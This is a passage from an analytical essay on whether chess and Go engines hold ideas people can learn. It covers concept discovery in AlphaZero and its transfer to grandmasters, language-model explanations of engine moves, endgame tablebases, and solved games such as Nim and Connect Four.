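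*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the moves stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, their new moves contributed less to good play on average than familiar ones, but afterwards quality rose as novelty increased.

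A natural experiment supports the claim that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an earlier study of Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites work that dates the improvement to early 2017, when a strong engine became freely available, and finds much larger gains among younger players.

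Chess shows no such jump. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021 with the best engines' recommendations. The quality of the decisions rose steadily throughout. Only the youngest top players improved markedly faster in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. Yet Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Both can be true if his new style was about as good as his old one, because a measure of quality wouldn't detect that change.

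The difference between the games probably reflects their history. Chess players had been learning from very strong engines for about two decades before AlphaZero, so they had less to learn from a still stronger one. Go professionals had no program above their own level until AlphaGo suddenly surpassed them.

The inverted U is harder to test if people learn from engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in agreement between Go players and programs, and suggests that people are copying the programs' moves and passing them on. If so, a new engine tested on recent games will match people partly because they studied its predecessors. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by using games that ended in 2015, but in chess, no recent collection of games is free of engine influence.

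### Same concepts, different moves

The 2020 match rates don't reliably show which engine has human concepts. Leela's best match rate was higher than Stockfish's, even though Stockfish still relied on handwritten human rules and Leela had learned without them. So an engine can have the same concepts as a player and still choose a different move, because it weighs them differently or searches further.

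Players can choose different moves without having different concepts. In the Maia-2 experiment by Jiao and colleagues, changing the rating setting greatly changed the network's moves but hardly changed its readable concepts. The clock has a comparable effect. Dziwniel and Lu studied positions in which people were short of time. The people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, and the network blundered on 11.4 per cent when given the real clock times. When the researchers gave it clock times that showed plenty of time left, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent. Both runs used the same positions and network weights, so a missing concept can't explain the extra mistakes.

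Agreement is just as ambiguous. A person may recapture a piece out of habit, and an engine may make the same move because it has examined a million continuations. In the AlphaGo Zero study, the networks that matched fewer professional moves better predicted the winners of the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of about 0.18 against 0.21 for the human-trained network. (These figures come from the paper's table; a sentence in its text reverses the comparison.) The networks that matched fewer moves evidently evaluated the positions at least as well as the human-trained one.

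Disagreements are more informative when they follow a pattern and the engine rates the human move much lower than its own. The Go engine KataGo has a companion network that imitates human players of a chosen strength and era. A researcher could use it to find positions where nearly all professionals before AlphaGo would have played one move, but another would score several points more by KataGo's estimate. If many of those positions had something in common, such as an open 3-3 point, the engine's choices probably reflect an idea that the professionals lacked. Otherwise, the engine may just have calculated better in each position.

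## Can people learn ideas that only the engine had?

If an engine disagrees with people because it has an idea they lack, strong players who study the idea should start to find the engine's moves in new positions. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) by extracting concepts from AlphaZero and trying to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. McGrath and colleagues had started from a list of human concepts. Such a list can't contain an idea that people lack, so Schut's team needed a method that works without one.

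### Finding a concept by contrast

The researchers compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it had rated clearly lower, and looked for something that the network represents more strongly along the first. They describe a concept as a vector v, with weights v₁ to vₙ for the activations in a layer. As in a linear probe, a position's score for the concept is the weighted sum of its activations, written v · z, but nobody labels the positions. Instead, the researchers look for the vector that makes

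|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while meeting the condition

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t, where z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along the rejected one. Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, as it did for McGrath's probes. Suppose a layer had only three activations:

| Position | First activation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
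| Chosen line, after one move | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chosen line, after two moves | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, so the smallest suitable vector has all its weight on that activation. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a usable condition must require some minimum difference. The layers the team searched have 16,384 activations, and a single pair of lines would leave many possible vectors. The team therefore added more rejected lines, including some that branch off from the chosen line only after a move or two.

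A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reversed the inequality, so the concept had to be weaker along the chosen line.

The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. They wanted to find knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in its training, since both versions would already have beginners' knowledge.

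The team first tested the method on concepts that already have names and found that it produced good vectors from little data. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, also describes concept amplification, a form of steering. The researchers strengthened a concept in the network's activations while the network worked on puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite. The suite sorts its puzzles by human themes, so this test supports the method more than it supports any of the new concepts.

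### A weaker network as the first student

The search produced many vectors, some of which fitted only a single position. To remove these, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from each concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's policy on some of those positions, then tested it on others.

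As a control, some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, because any lesson from a much stronger player might help. Students that had studied a concept's positions improved considerably more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they matched the final network as often as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

These students also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The method may partly be a way to find instructive positions. The student receives only the positions selected using the vector and the final network's preferences among the moves, not the vector itself.

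This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A novelty test then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

### What the novelty test compares

The novelty test relies on rank, the number of independent directions in a set of data. If a layer had three activations and the third always equalled the sum of the other two, its rank would be 2, because the third adds no information. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and as many from grandmaster games, then calculated the rank of the activations:

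| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games produce 412 more independent directions than human games do, or about 5 per cent more. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts absent from human games. They considered whether the difference might come from more varied positions in AlphaZero's games, but at the network's input the two sets of games have almost the same number of independent directions, and the human games have slightly more.

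The ranks show how varied AlphaZero's responses are to each kind of game, not what grandmasters know, because AlphaZero's network processed both sets of positions. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears on the board because strong opponents prevent it. A position from a human game may also activate a concept that neither player had in mind. Finally, two sets of positions can have equal input ranks but differ in the arrangements of pieces that affect the later layers.

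The filter for individual concepts has the same limitation. For each vector, the team calculated

novelty = error when rebuilt from human games − error when rebuilt from AlphaZero's games

Each rebuilding combines a fixed number of the main directions in one set of activations. If the error were 0.30 using human games and 0.25 using AlphaZero's, the novelty would be 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if the error was lower with AlphaZero's games for every number of directions they tried. A concept that passes this test may still occur in human games.

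Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective. Nearly any new idea is related to a familiar one, such as sacrificing material for activity, and people have to describe it in existing words. They argue that an idea can still be new if it applies a familiar one in positions where players would not have considered it.

### The grandmasters' puzzles

The study of the grandmasters had three phases. Each player first tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each of three or four concepts. The player then studied the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a position illustrated, or what any concept was.

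They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 out of 16. The journal version changes the count to 7 out of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, when it should be 9.

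Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice because they studied it again in the second phase. Three players saw 24 different positions, and the fourth saw about 32. All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for one concept, then two of four after studying AlphaZero's lines. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. If Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, and each side has spent one extra move.

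Black castles kingside, where moving the pawn to h6 has weakened the king's shelter. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six by the usual count, then continues developing pieces instead of attacking immediately. According to Schut and colleagues, White is then better, but would have a lost position if Black's pawn were not on h6.

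Players already know that provoking a weakness before retreating can be useful, but it is much less obvious that the weakness will justify a queen sacrifice four moves later.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. Five moves later in one line, it sacrifices a pawn by advancing it to b4, in front of White's king on b1. This gains space and opens lines while Black is badly placed, but it goes against the usual advice about material and king safety. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained clearly that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later plays b4. The grandmaster called the b4 plan "not natural".

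Another concept, about gaining space, did not transfer. The preprint's examples include the pawn moves g4 and a4, on opposite sides of the board. The phrase "gain space" describes both moves, but every grandmaster already knows that pawn advances gain space. They would need to learn when such an advance is better than the alternatives, and a few examples may not be enough to teach that.

### Did they learn the concepts?

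Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25 to 47 per cent. If the puzzles were independent and nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so their performance probably did improve.

The results for single concepts are much less certain. A player with a steady one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would score 0 out of 4 and then at least 2 out of 4 about 8 per cent of the time. Among 13 concepts, about one such case would occur by luck, so the score in the bishop example is weak evidence that the player learned that concept. Each player also studied a different set of concepts, so no result could be checked against a second player's.

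The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed level on three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as uniform as those results allow, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures.

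The players might also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. By the last phase, they had seen a dozen or more positions in which AlphaZero chose a surprising move, and they might have learned only to distrust their first choice and look for something strange. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this experienced are harder to influence in this way because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

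Control groups would have helped show what the players learned. One group could have practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, to measure the effect of warming up. Another could have studied its lines in positions unrelated to the concepts, as the networks in the control condition did. If the second group improved just as much, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. World champions have little time, which explains why the study was small, but the same design would work with a larger group of other grandmasters.

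The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, not the quality of the move. The team discarded pairs of lines that the search rated almost equally, but a grandmaster's answer may be a third move nearly as good as AlphaZero's. In the bishop puzzle, a player who goes straight to e3 and never gives up the queen might lose very little expected score. Grading every answer by that loss would show whether the players had learned to play better or only more like AlphaZero.

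In a study that Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, world champions at first missed three quarters of AlphaZero's choices. After a short period of study, they found nearly half of its choices in new positions. This improvement suggests that the engine's moves depended on more than the details of each position, although a general change in what the players looked for could also have helped.

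### Examples without a rule

The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students do when they solve puzzles on one theme. Nobody gave them a rule or has since derived one from their answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas are heuristics, which a person must be able to state. The players may have acquired a feeling for certain positions that they couldn't put into words.

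The researchers looked for connections between the new concepts and familiar ones only after they found the vectors. They built a graph whose links reflect how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles was linked to White's space and to recapturing material. The preprint also reports links to king safety.

The new concept tended to lead to more space, but already having a lot of space made the concept less likely. The researchers suggest that a plan to gain space is easier to carry out when there is more left to gain. This explanation is reasonable, but it is an interpretation of a graph that they drew up afterwards and the players never saw. The description "provoke a weakness, improve your pieces and gain space" would also fit thousands of positions in which AlphaZero plays something else.

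Schut and colleagues roughly describe another concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In their example, most players would capture a pawn on h5 with a rook and continue attacking Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which the researchers say is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The description fits the plan, but it doesn't help a player decide when to abandon an attack. The researchers warn that such labels oversimplify.

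A direct test would be to give a written candidate rule, without any examples, to players who had not taken part. If they then did as well on new positions as players who had studied the examples, the rule would have captured the idea. If they did no better than before, the rule would have missed what the examples taught.

### Putting an engine's move into words

Other researchers have tried to produce the words directly by connecting an engine to a language model. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, started with concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and passed pawns. For each concept, they took the positions with the top and bottom 5 per cent of scores, then found a direction in a Leela network's activations that separates the two groups. The directions classified new positions with an average accuracy of 91 per cent, although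 leaving out the middle 90 per cent of positions made this easier.

To comment on a move, their program measures each concept before and after it and selects those that changed most. It passes these to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, together with the engine's evaluation, and GPT-4o writes the comment. Five club players then rated comments on 50 moves, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness |
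|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The concepts helped mainly by preventing simple errors. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or nonexistent pieces fell from 46 per cent for GPT-4o alone to 20 per cent with the concepts added. The share that misunderstood long-term advantages stayed at 28 per cent, so the program was no better at explaining the kind of plan that surprised the grandmasters.

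The raters judged whether a comment was true of the position, not whether it gave the engine's reason for a move. The engine hadn't even chosen the moves, which came from games between people on the forum. A concept can also change after a move without being the reason for it. For example, a rook move that gives checkmate may also increase the rook's mobility, but nobody would play it for that reason. The program also couldn't express an idea that people lack, because it can use only the terms on Stockfish's list.

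### An explainer that chooses its own moves

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) let a language model read a chess network's activations directly. Their system, QUEEN, connects a recent Leela network to a small general-purpose language model. They first trained the added connections on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check after a given series of moves, and then fine-tuned the system on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model.

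After that, QUEEN learned largely from its own analysis. It proposed three moves and explained the position after each one. Another language model combined the three explanations into one for the original position, and the researchers trained QUEEN to produce that explanation directly. They used Stockfish to filter out bad lines. The procedure resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search produces text.

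Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated Lichess rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's blitz rating of 2730. In ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97 per cent of the time, and its whole predicted line avoided one 67 per cent of the time.

QUEEN's prose was less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly and gave itself 3.61. It may have favored its own style, but QUEEN's errors are easy to find. In one published example, QUEEN recommends a sensible queen move to c2 but describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, when Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

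QUEEN is weaker than the Leela network it contains. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language. If they are right, the gap gives a rough idea of how much strength is lost by putting that knowledge into words. But a small language model may also read the activations imperfectly or make other mistakes, which would widen the gap.

The team also built a version that learned its first explanations from Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation instead of from GPT-5.6 Sol. A program searched for good moves, using Stockfish's neural network to score positions. It then calculated how each move changed the terms of the handcrafted evaluation and described up to three of the largest changes in sentences. For example, it might explain that a move centralizes a knight, although it had chosen the move by the neural network's score. This version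 was stronger than the original in each of the first four rounds, so Stockfish's deleted rules still work well for describing moves chosen without them.

### Is the explanation the engine's reason?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and then invents a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54 per cent of the time, which makes simple copying unlikely. It also means that QUEEN's explanations in those cases can't be accounts of why Leela chose its move, because they explain a different one.

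QUEEN depends on what Leela's network has learned. An early version of QUEEN avoided a mistake on the first move in 74 per cent of tactical puzzles. That fell to 10 per cent when the researchers replaced the network with a plain list of the pieces and their squares. But a language model can use Leela's activations to find a good move and still describe that move using concepts that played no part in choosing it.

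*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* scores an explanation by how well its ideas generalize to new positions. The researchers state that this does not test whether the ideas match the engine's internal reasoning. By this measure, explanations from eight language models often relied on superficial observations.

Even a language model's explanation of its own move may not reflect why it chose that move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles by checking whether another model could work out the chosen move from the explanation. It could do so easily when the explanation contained hints such as the move itself. Once Parfenova masked these hints, the explanation added little to what the board showed. Explanations still had some influence, because a plausible one from a different puzzle made the correct move less likely.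 Parfenova concludes that fluent explanations are only limited evidence of faithful reasoning.

One way to test a stated reason is to change the position. Schut and colleagues report that the queen sacrifice fails if Black's pawn is not on h6, which confirms that the sacrifice depends on the pawn. Testing whether the network chooses the sacrifice for that reason would require changing its activations. Jenner and colleagues did this for the knight sacrifice on g6, and found that changing the information stored at h4 made Leela's network less likely to choose the right move. Their experiment would support an explanation of that sacrifice that cited the rook's checkmate on h4. A similar test of QUEEN's sentences would change the activations for the feature a sentence cites and check whether the recommended move changes too.

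## What is left of heuristics in perfect play?

QUEEN's explanations may not match how Leela chooses its moves, but researchers can at least examine Leela's network for the reasons. A tablebase plays perfectly with only a stored result for each position. Chess tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. If heuristics disappear as play improves, there should be little left of them in tablebase play.

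### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers compute a tablebase from the end of the game. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recalls that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built some of the first tablebases, explained the method with a parable in which God calculates the "endgame" with all 32 pieces.

With only a king and rook against a king, the program lists every arrangement of the three pieces, once with each side to move. It marks the checkmates and then works backwards:

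1. Black's king is on g8, White's king on g6 and White's rook on a8. This is checkmate.
2. The rook is on a1 instead, and it is White's move. White wins in one move by playing the rook to a8.
3. The rook is on a1, Black's king is on h8, and it is Black's move. The only legal move is to g8, so Black is lost.

In general, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats these two checks until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

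An entry in an endgame table can be as small as one byte. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, planned such a table for queen against two bishops. Rotating and reflecting the board reduced the placements of the two kings to 462. Each bishop can reach 32 squares and the queen 64, which gives 462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632 positions for each side to move. Each position's byte records whether it is won and in how many moves. To play, a program looks up the positions it can reach and picks the one with the fastest win. No entry records a pin or an exposed king, and the program doesn't have to compute either.

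### Gwern's argument

In the online discussion of the AlphaZero study, Gwern Branwen used tablebases to argue that the best play may often have no explanation. The argument starts from the facts that a tablebase's play is provably optimal and that a tablebase doesn't think, as we know from how programmers compute it. But "optimal" often means "fastest". Suppose an odd king move mates in 20 and a natural rook check mates in 24. The tablebase plays the king move, although the check also wins. Some of the strangeness of tablebase play comes from choosing the fastest win.

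Gwern grants that people can often describe a tablebase's moves in chess terms, such as exposing the king, but says that in many cases the only reason for a move is "because it works". The tablebase may suddenly move its king one square, and the opponent loses twenty moves later because the king lands on exactly the right square between a bishop and a knight. Gwern gives no figures for how often this happens. Measuring it would require fixing a list of rules in advance and counting how many of the tablebase's moves they predict.

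Gwern concludes that there is nothing to interpret, "only brute facts". This doesn't follow from how programmers compute the table. The method explains why the table contains no ideas, but the results could still follow a pattern nobody has noticed. A computer could solve the game of Nim by the same backward method, and that table would contain no ideas either, yet one short rule, explained below, predicts every entry.

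Gwern also expects a database's moves to become more alien as it covers more pieces, and suspects that engines may become less human as they improve. But an engine can't store every chess position. By one estimate there are 10^50 legal positions, while the grandmaster-level transformer discussed earlier has 270 million parameters. A network that small has to rely on regularities. If many good moves have no reason except that they work, an engine would have to find most of them by search.

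### The human window

Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, worried about unexplained perfect play in the 1970s. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes his account of a 1977 demonstration in Toronto. Thompson had computed a table for the endgame of queen against rook, which has about 4 million positions. The side with the queen nearly always wins in theory, and masters could ordinarily win it against any human defender. International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day played the queen's side against Thompson's table and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense, but neither the program nor Thompson could provide them.

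The masters' rules had therefore been good enough only because human defenders also played imperfectly. The masters were facing perfect defense for the first time, so their failure doesn't show that no better rules exist for this endgame.

Michie asked two things of a program: whether a person could understand it, and whether a person could carry it out. Van Emden and Vellino apply these tests to four ways of playing queen against rook:

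| Program | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess and a search to the end of the game | Yes | No, there are too many moves to follow |
| A series of subgoals, each with a short search | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that match types of position to moves | Yes | Yes |
| A table of every position | No | Yes, like looking up a number in a phone book |

Michie called the overlap, where a person can do both, the "human window". The subgoals in the second row might include driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Each subgoal needs a much shallower search than the whole endgame.

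Michie's concern extended beyond chess. When computers took over a rolling mill at the Hoogovens steel company, the human operators stayed on to step in if something went wrong, but they couldn't understand what the computers were doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was working well, and after learning to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

Van Emden and Vellino add an efficiency argument for the middle of the table. A full search takes a lot of time, and a full lookup table takes a lot of memory. A program can save much of either by using a little of the other, so the most efficient program should mix the two. They infer that efficiency favors programs with concepts. But a person may not be able to apply those concepts. Stockfish and Leela both combine stored knowledge with search, and neither fits in the human window.

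### Extracting rules from endgame tables

In 1983, Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight proved that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Until then, endgame books had taught that the defender could draw with a setup devised by Kling and Horwitz.

John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this endgame using the table, which contained no explanations. When researchers later tested his play, they found that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master all of it. He also divided one of the table's longest wins into five phases.

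Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose queen against two bishops, which they considered even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the grandmasters were "apparently awed" by the problem, but some may have had no time for an unusual request. Even a good answer would have described only one line of play, and a player needs rules for the other positions too.

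The researchers also wanted a computer to invent the concepts itself. Their program CIGOL started with a much easier task, learning which arrangements of two kings and a rook are illegal when it is White's move. About a third of the 64³ = 262,144 arrangements are illegal. The program received two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. It first proposed a rule that was too broad, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation between two numbers, provisionally called p39, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted.

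CIGOL found a concept that people use, without starting from a list of such concepts. But the user had to recognize the concept and correct the program's mistakes, and the task didn't involve choosing a move, so the result fell far short of explaining a 71-move win.

In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) use a table to divide an endgame, such as queen against rook, into stages with different objectives. Their method then learns a separate evaluation function for each stage, which a search uses to choose moves. They accepted slower wins in return for a plan that people can understand, but they wanted it to reach its goals as reliably as a human expert would.

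Teaching people correct rules can still make them perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave people rules that a program had learned. Compared with people who learned on their own, people did significantly better when the rules stayed within two measurable limits, which the researchers call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it.

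In 1988, Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. At the lowest level, a program only has to perform better as it gets more data. At the next, it must also provide hypotheses and explanations, and at the highest, it must be able to teach a hypothesis to a person. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo at the lowest level. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's lines falls between levels, because the grandmasters apparently learned something although nobody stated a hypothesis.

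### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To play perfectly, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of ones** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

The rule is to make every count even. Here only the twos column is odd, so the player should take two objects from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5. No other move wins, because changing only the twos column would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and players can't add objects.

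The opponent must now change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a heap with a one there, and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The heap gets smaller because its leftmost changed digit goes from one to zero. When all the heaps are empty, every count is zero, which is even, so the player who keeps making the counts even takes the last object.

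A table of perfect play for three Nim heaps of up to 1,000 objects each would have about a billion entries. The rule reproduces all of them and also works for larger heaps, although networks trained by self-play have trouble learning it. A heuristic that a beginner might discover survives as a special case of this rule: with two heaps left, make them equal and then copy the opponent's moves.

### Connect Four

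Connect Four has no known rule as simple as Nim's. Players drop pieces into seven columns, each six squares high, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp credits James D. Allen with the first solution, announced on 1 October 1988, and Victor Allis with an independent one 15 days later.

In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (1988), Allis calculated that the game has at most 7.1 × 10^13 positions and estimated that a full table would take at least 4 terabytes, which was unrealistic then. He instead gave his program, VICTOR, nine strategic rules and proved each of them correct.

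Allis also describes a complete drawing strategy for Black, who moves second, on a board with six columns and an even number of rows:

- If White plays in one of the two leftmost or two rightmost columns, play in the same column.
- When White first plays in one of the two middle columns, play in the other one.
- After that, answer a move in a middle column by playing directly above it. If that column is full, play in the other middle column.

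The first rule gives Black every even-numbered square in the four outer columns. Any horizontal or diagonal line of four must cross both middle columns and two outer ones. Black owns the outer squares of any horizontal line in an even row, and gets at least one of the two middle squares in each odd row. The two outer squares of a diagonal are always one or three rows apart, so one of them is in an even row and belongs to Black. White never gets more than two adjacent squares in a column, so it can't complete a line of four in any direction.

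A person can learn this strategy in a few minutes. On the standard board, which has one more column, VICTOR found drawing rules for Black only if White doesn't start in the middle column. White can force a win on that board, so the winning first move must be in the middle column. To prove the win, Allis had to add search to the nine rules. The resulting program used a database of about half a million positions and always won as White.

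A newer project, WeakC4, needs much less. According to Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, WeakC4 guarantees a win for the first player with about 150 kilobytes of data and no search during the game. It combines a small tree of opening moves with a compact language that describes how to play from certain positions. Its author reportedly used flash cards to memorize those positions. At one byte per character, 150 kilobytes is about the length of a short book, still far longer than the rule for Nim.

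### Every position, or one safe route

WeakC4 is a weak solution of Connect Four, meaning that it covers only the positions that can arise when the first player follows its instructions. A strong solution covers every legal position, including those that good players would never reach. It takes up about 14 terabytes, which ordinary compression reduces 40-fold to 350 gigabytes. WeakC4 is more than two million times smaller than the compressed version. Much of that saving comes from leaving out positions that the first player can avoid.

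On a smaller board, a player can follow a rule that guarantees a result and still play badly. When the board has eight columns, a to h, and only two rows, Allis's rule for Black is to pair the columns (a with b, c with d, and so on) and always answer White's move in the other column of the pair. Any horizontal four contains a whole pair, and White never gets both squares of a pair in the same row, so Black can't lose if he follows the rule from the first move.

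Suppose a player who knows only this rule takes over as Black mid-game. White has pieces on a1, h1 and h2, having just played a1, and Black has pieces on d1 and e1. Black can win by playing c1, because White can't then block both b1 and f1. But a player following the rule answers a1 with b1, and White blocks at c1. A player who follows the rule from the first move never wins, however badly White plays, because Black doesn't get both squares of a pair either.

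To win a won endgame, a player needs a method that works from any position they are likely to reach, even if it isn't the fastest. As when comparing engines with people, a test of chess heuristics should therefore count how often they turn a win into a draw or loss, rather than how often they miss the fastest win. Speed matters only if the method is so slow that the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, which is a real danger with two bishops against a knight.

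### How far does a game compress?

Whether heuristics can account for perfect play depends on how far the game's exact solution can be compressed. A useful description has to be short enough to learn and quick enough to apply, as Michie's human window requires. Every solution can be compressed into a short program, but that program may be too slow to use. For chess, the program would contain the rules and the backward method, and no computer could finish calculating the complete table for all 32 pieces.

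A rule that is usually right may still leave many exceptions to record. Suppose a table records whether each of a million positions is won, using one bit per position. A rule that is right for 99 per cent of them leaves 10,000 exceptions. Identifying each one takes about 20 bits, so a plain list of the exceptions takes 200,000 bits. The rule would be an excellent heuristic for a human player, but it makes the exact solution only about five times shorter. To do much better, someone would have to find a pattern in the exceptions.

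Perfect play is much easier to describe in some games than in others. Nim's solution fits in a sentence, and Connect Four's first-player win fits in a short book. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007 by combining a search from the starting position with an enormous endgame database, but this didn't produce a set of rules. Someone might still find rules for checkers, since a table of Nim positions wouldn't reveal the binary rule either. *solving games* makes the related point that whether a game can be solved depends on how far known procedures reduce the size of its solution, so no game can be labeled permanently unsolvable.

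Nobody knows how far perfect play in full chess or Go can be compressed. The evidence from chess endgames is mixed, since beginners can learn to mate with a rook, but Roycroft only partly mastered two bishops against a knight. Researchers could test this more systematically with seven-piece tablebases. They could fix the number of rules, find the best set for endgames with three, four, five, six and seven pieces, and count how often each set throws away a win or a draw. If errors rose steeply with each added piece, Gwern would probably be right about full chess. If they levelled off, short rules might account for much of perfect play even with all 32 pieces.

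## Do strong engines lack ideas that beginners have?

An engine can play far above human level without having learned a short rule that a beginner could state. Researchers have studied this most closely in Go, where strong programs misjudge ladders and ring-shaped groups of stones, and in Nim, where one rule determines which player can force a win from any position.

When a strong engine gets such a position wrong, its network may lack the concept or have a narrow version that works only on positions like those in its training. An engine that lacks the concept should make mistakes wherever it matters, while one with a narrow version should do well on common positions and worse on unfamiliar ones.

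### Reading a ladder

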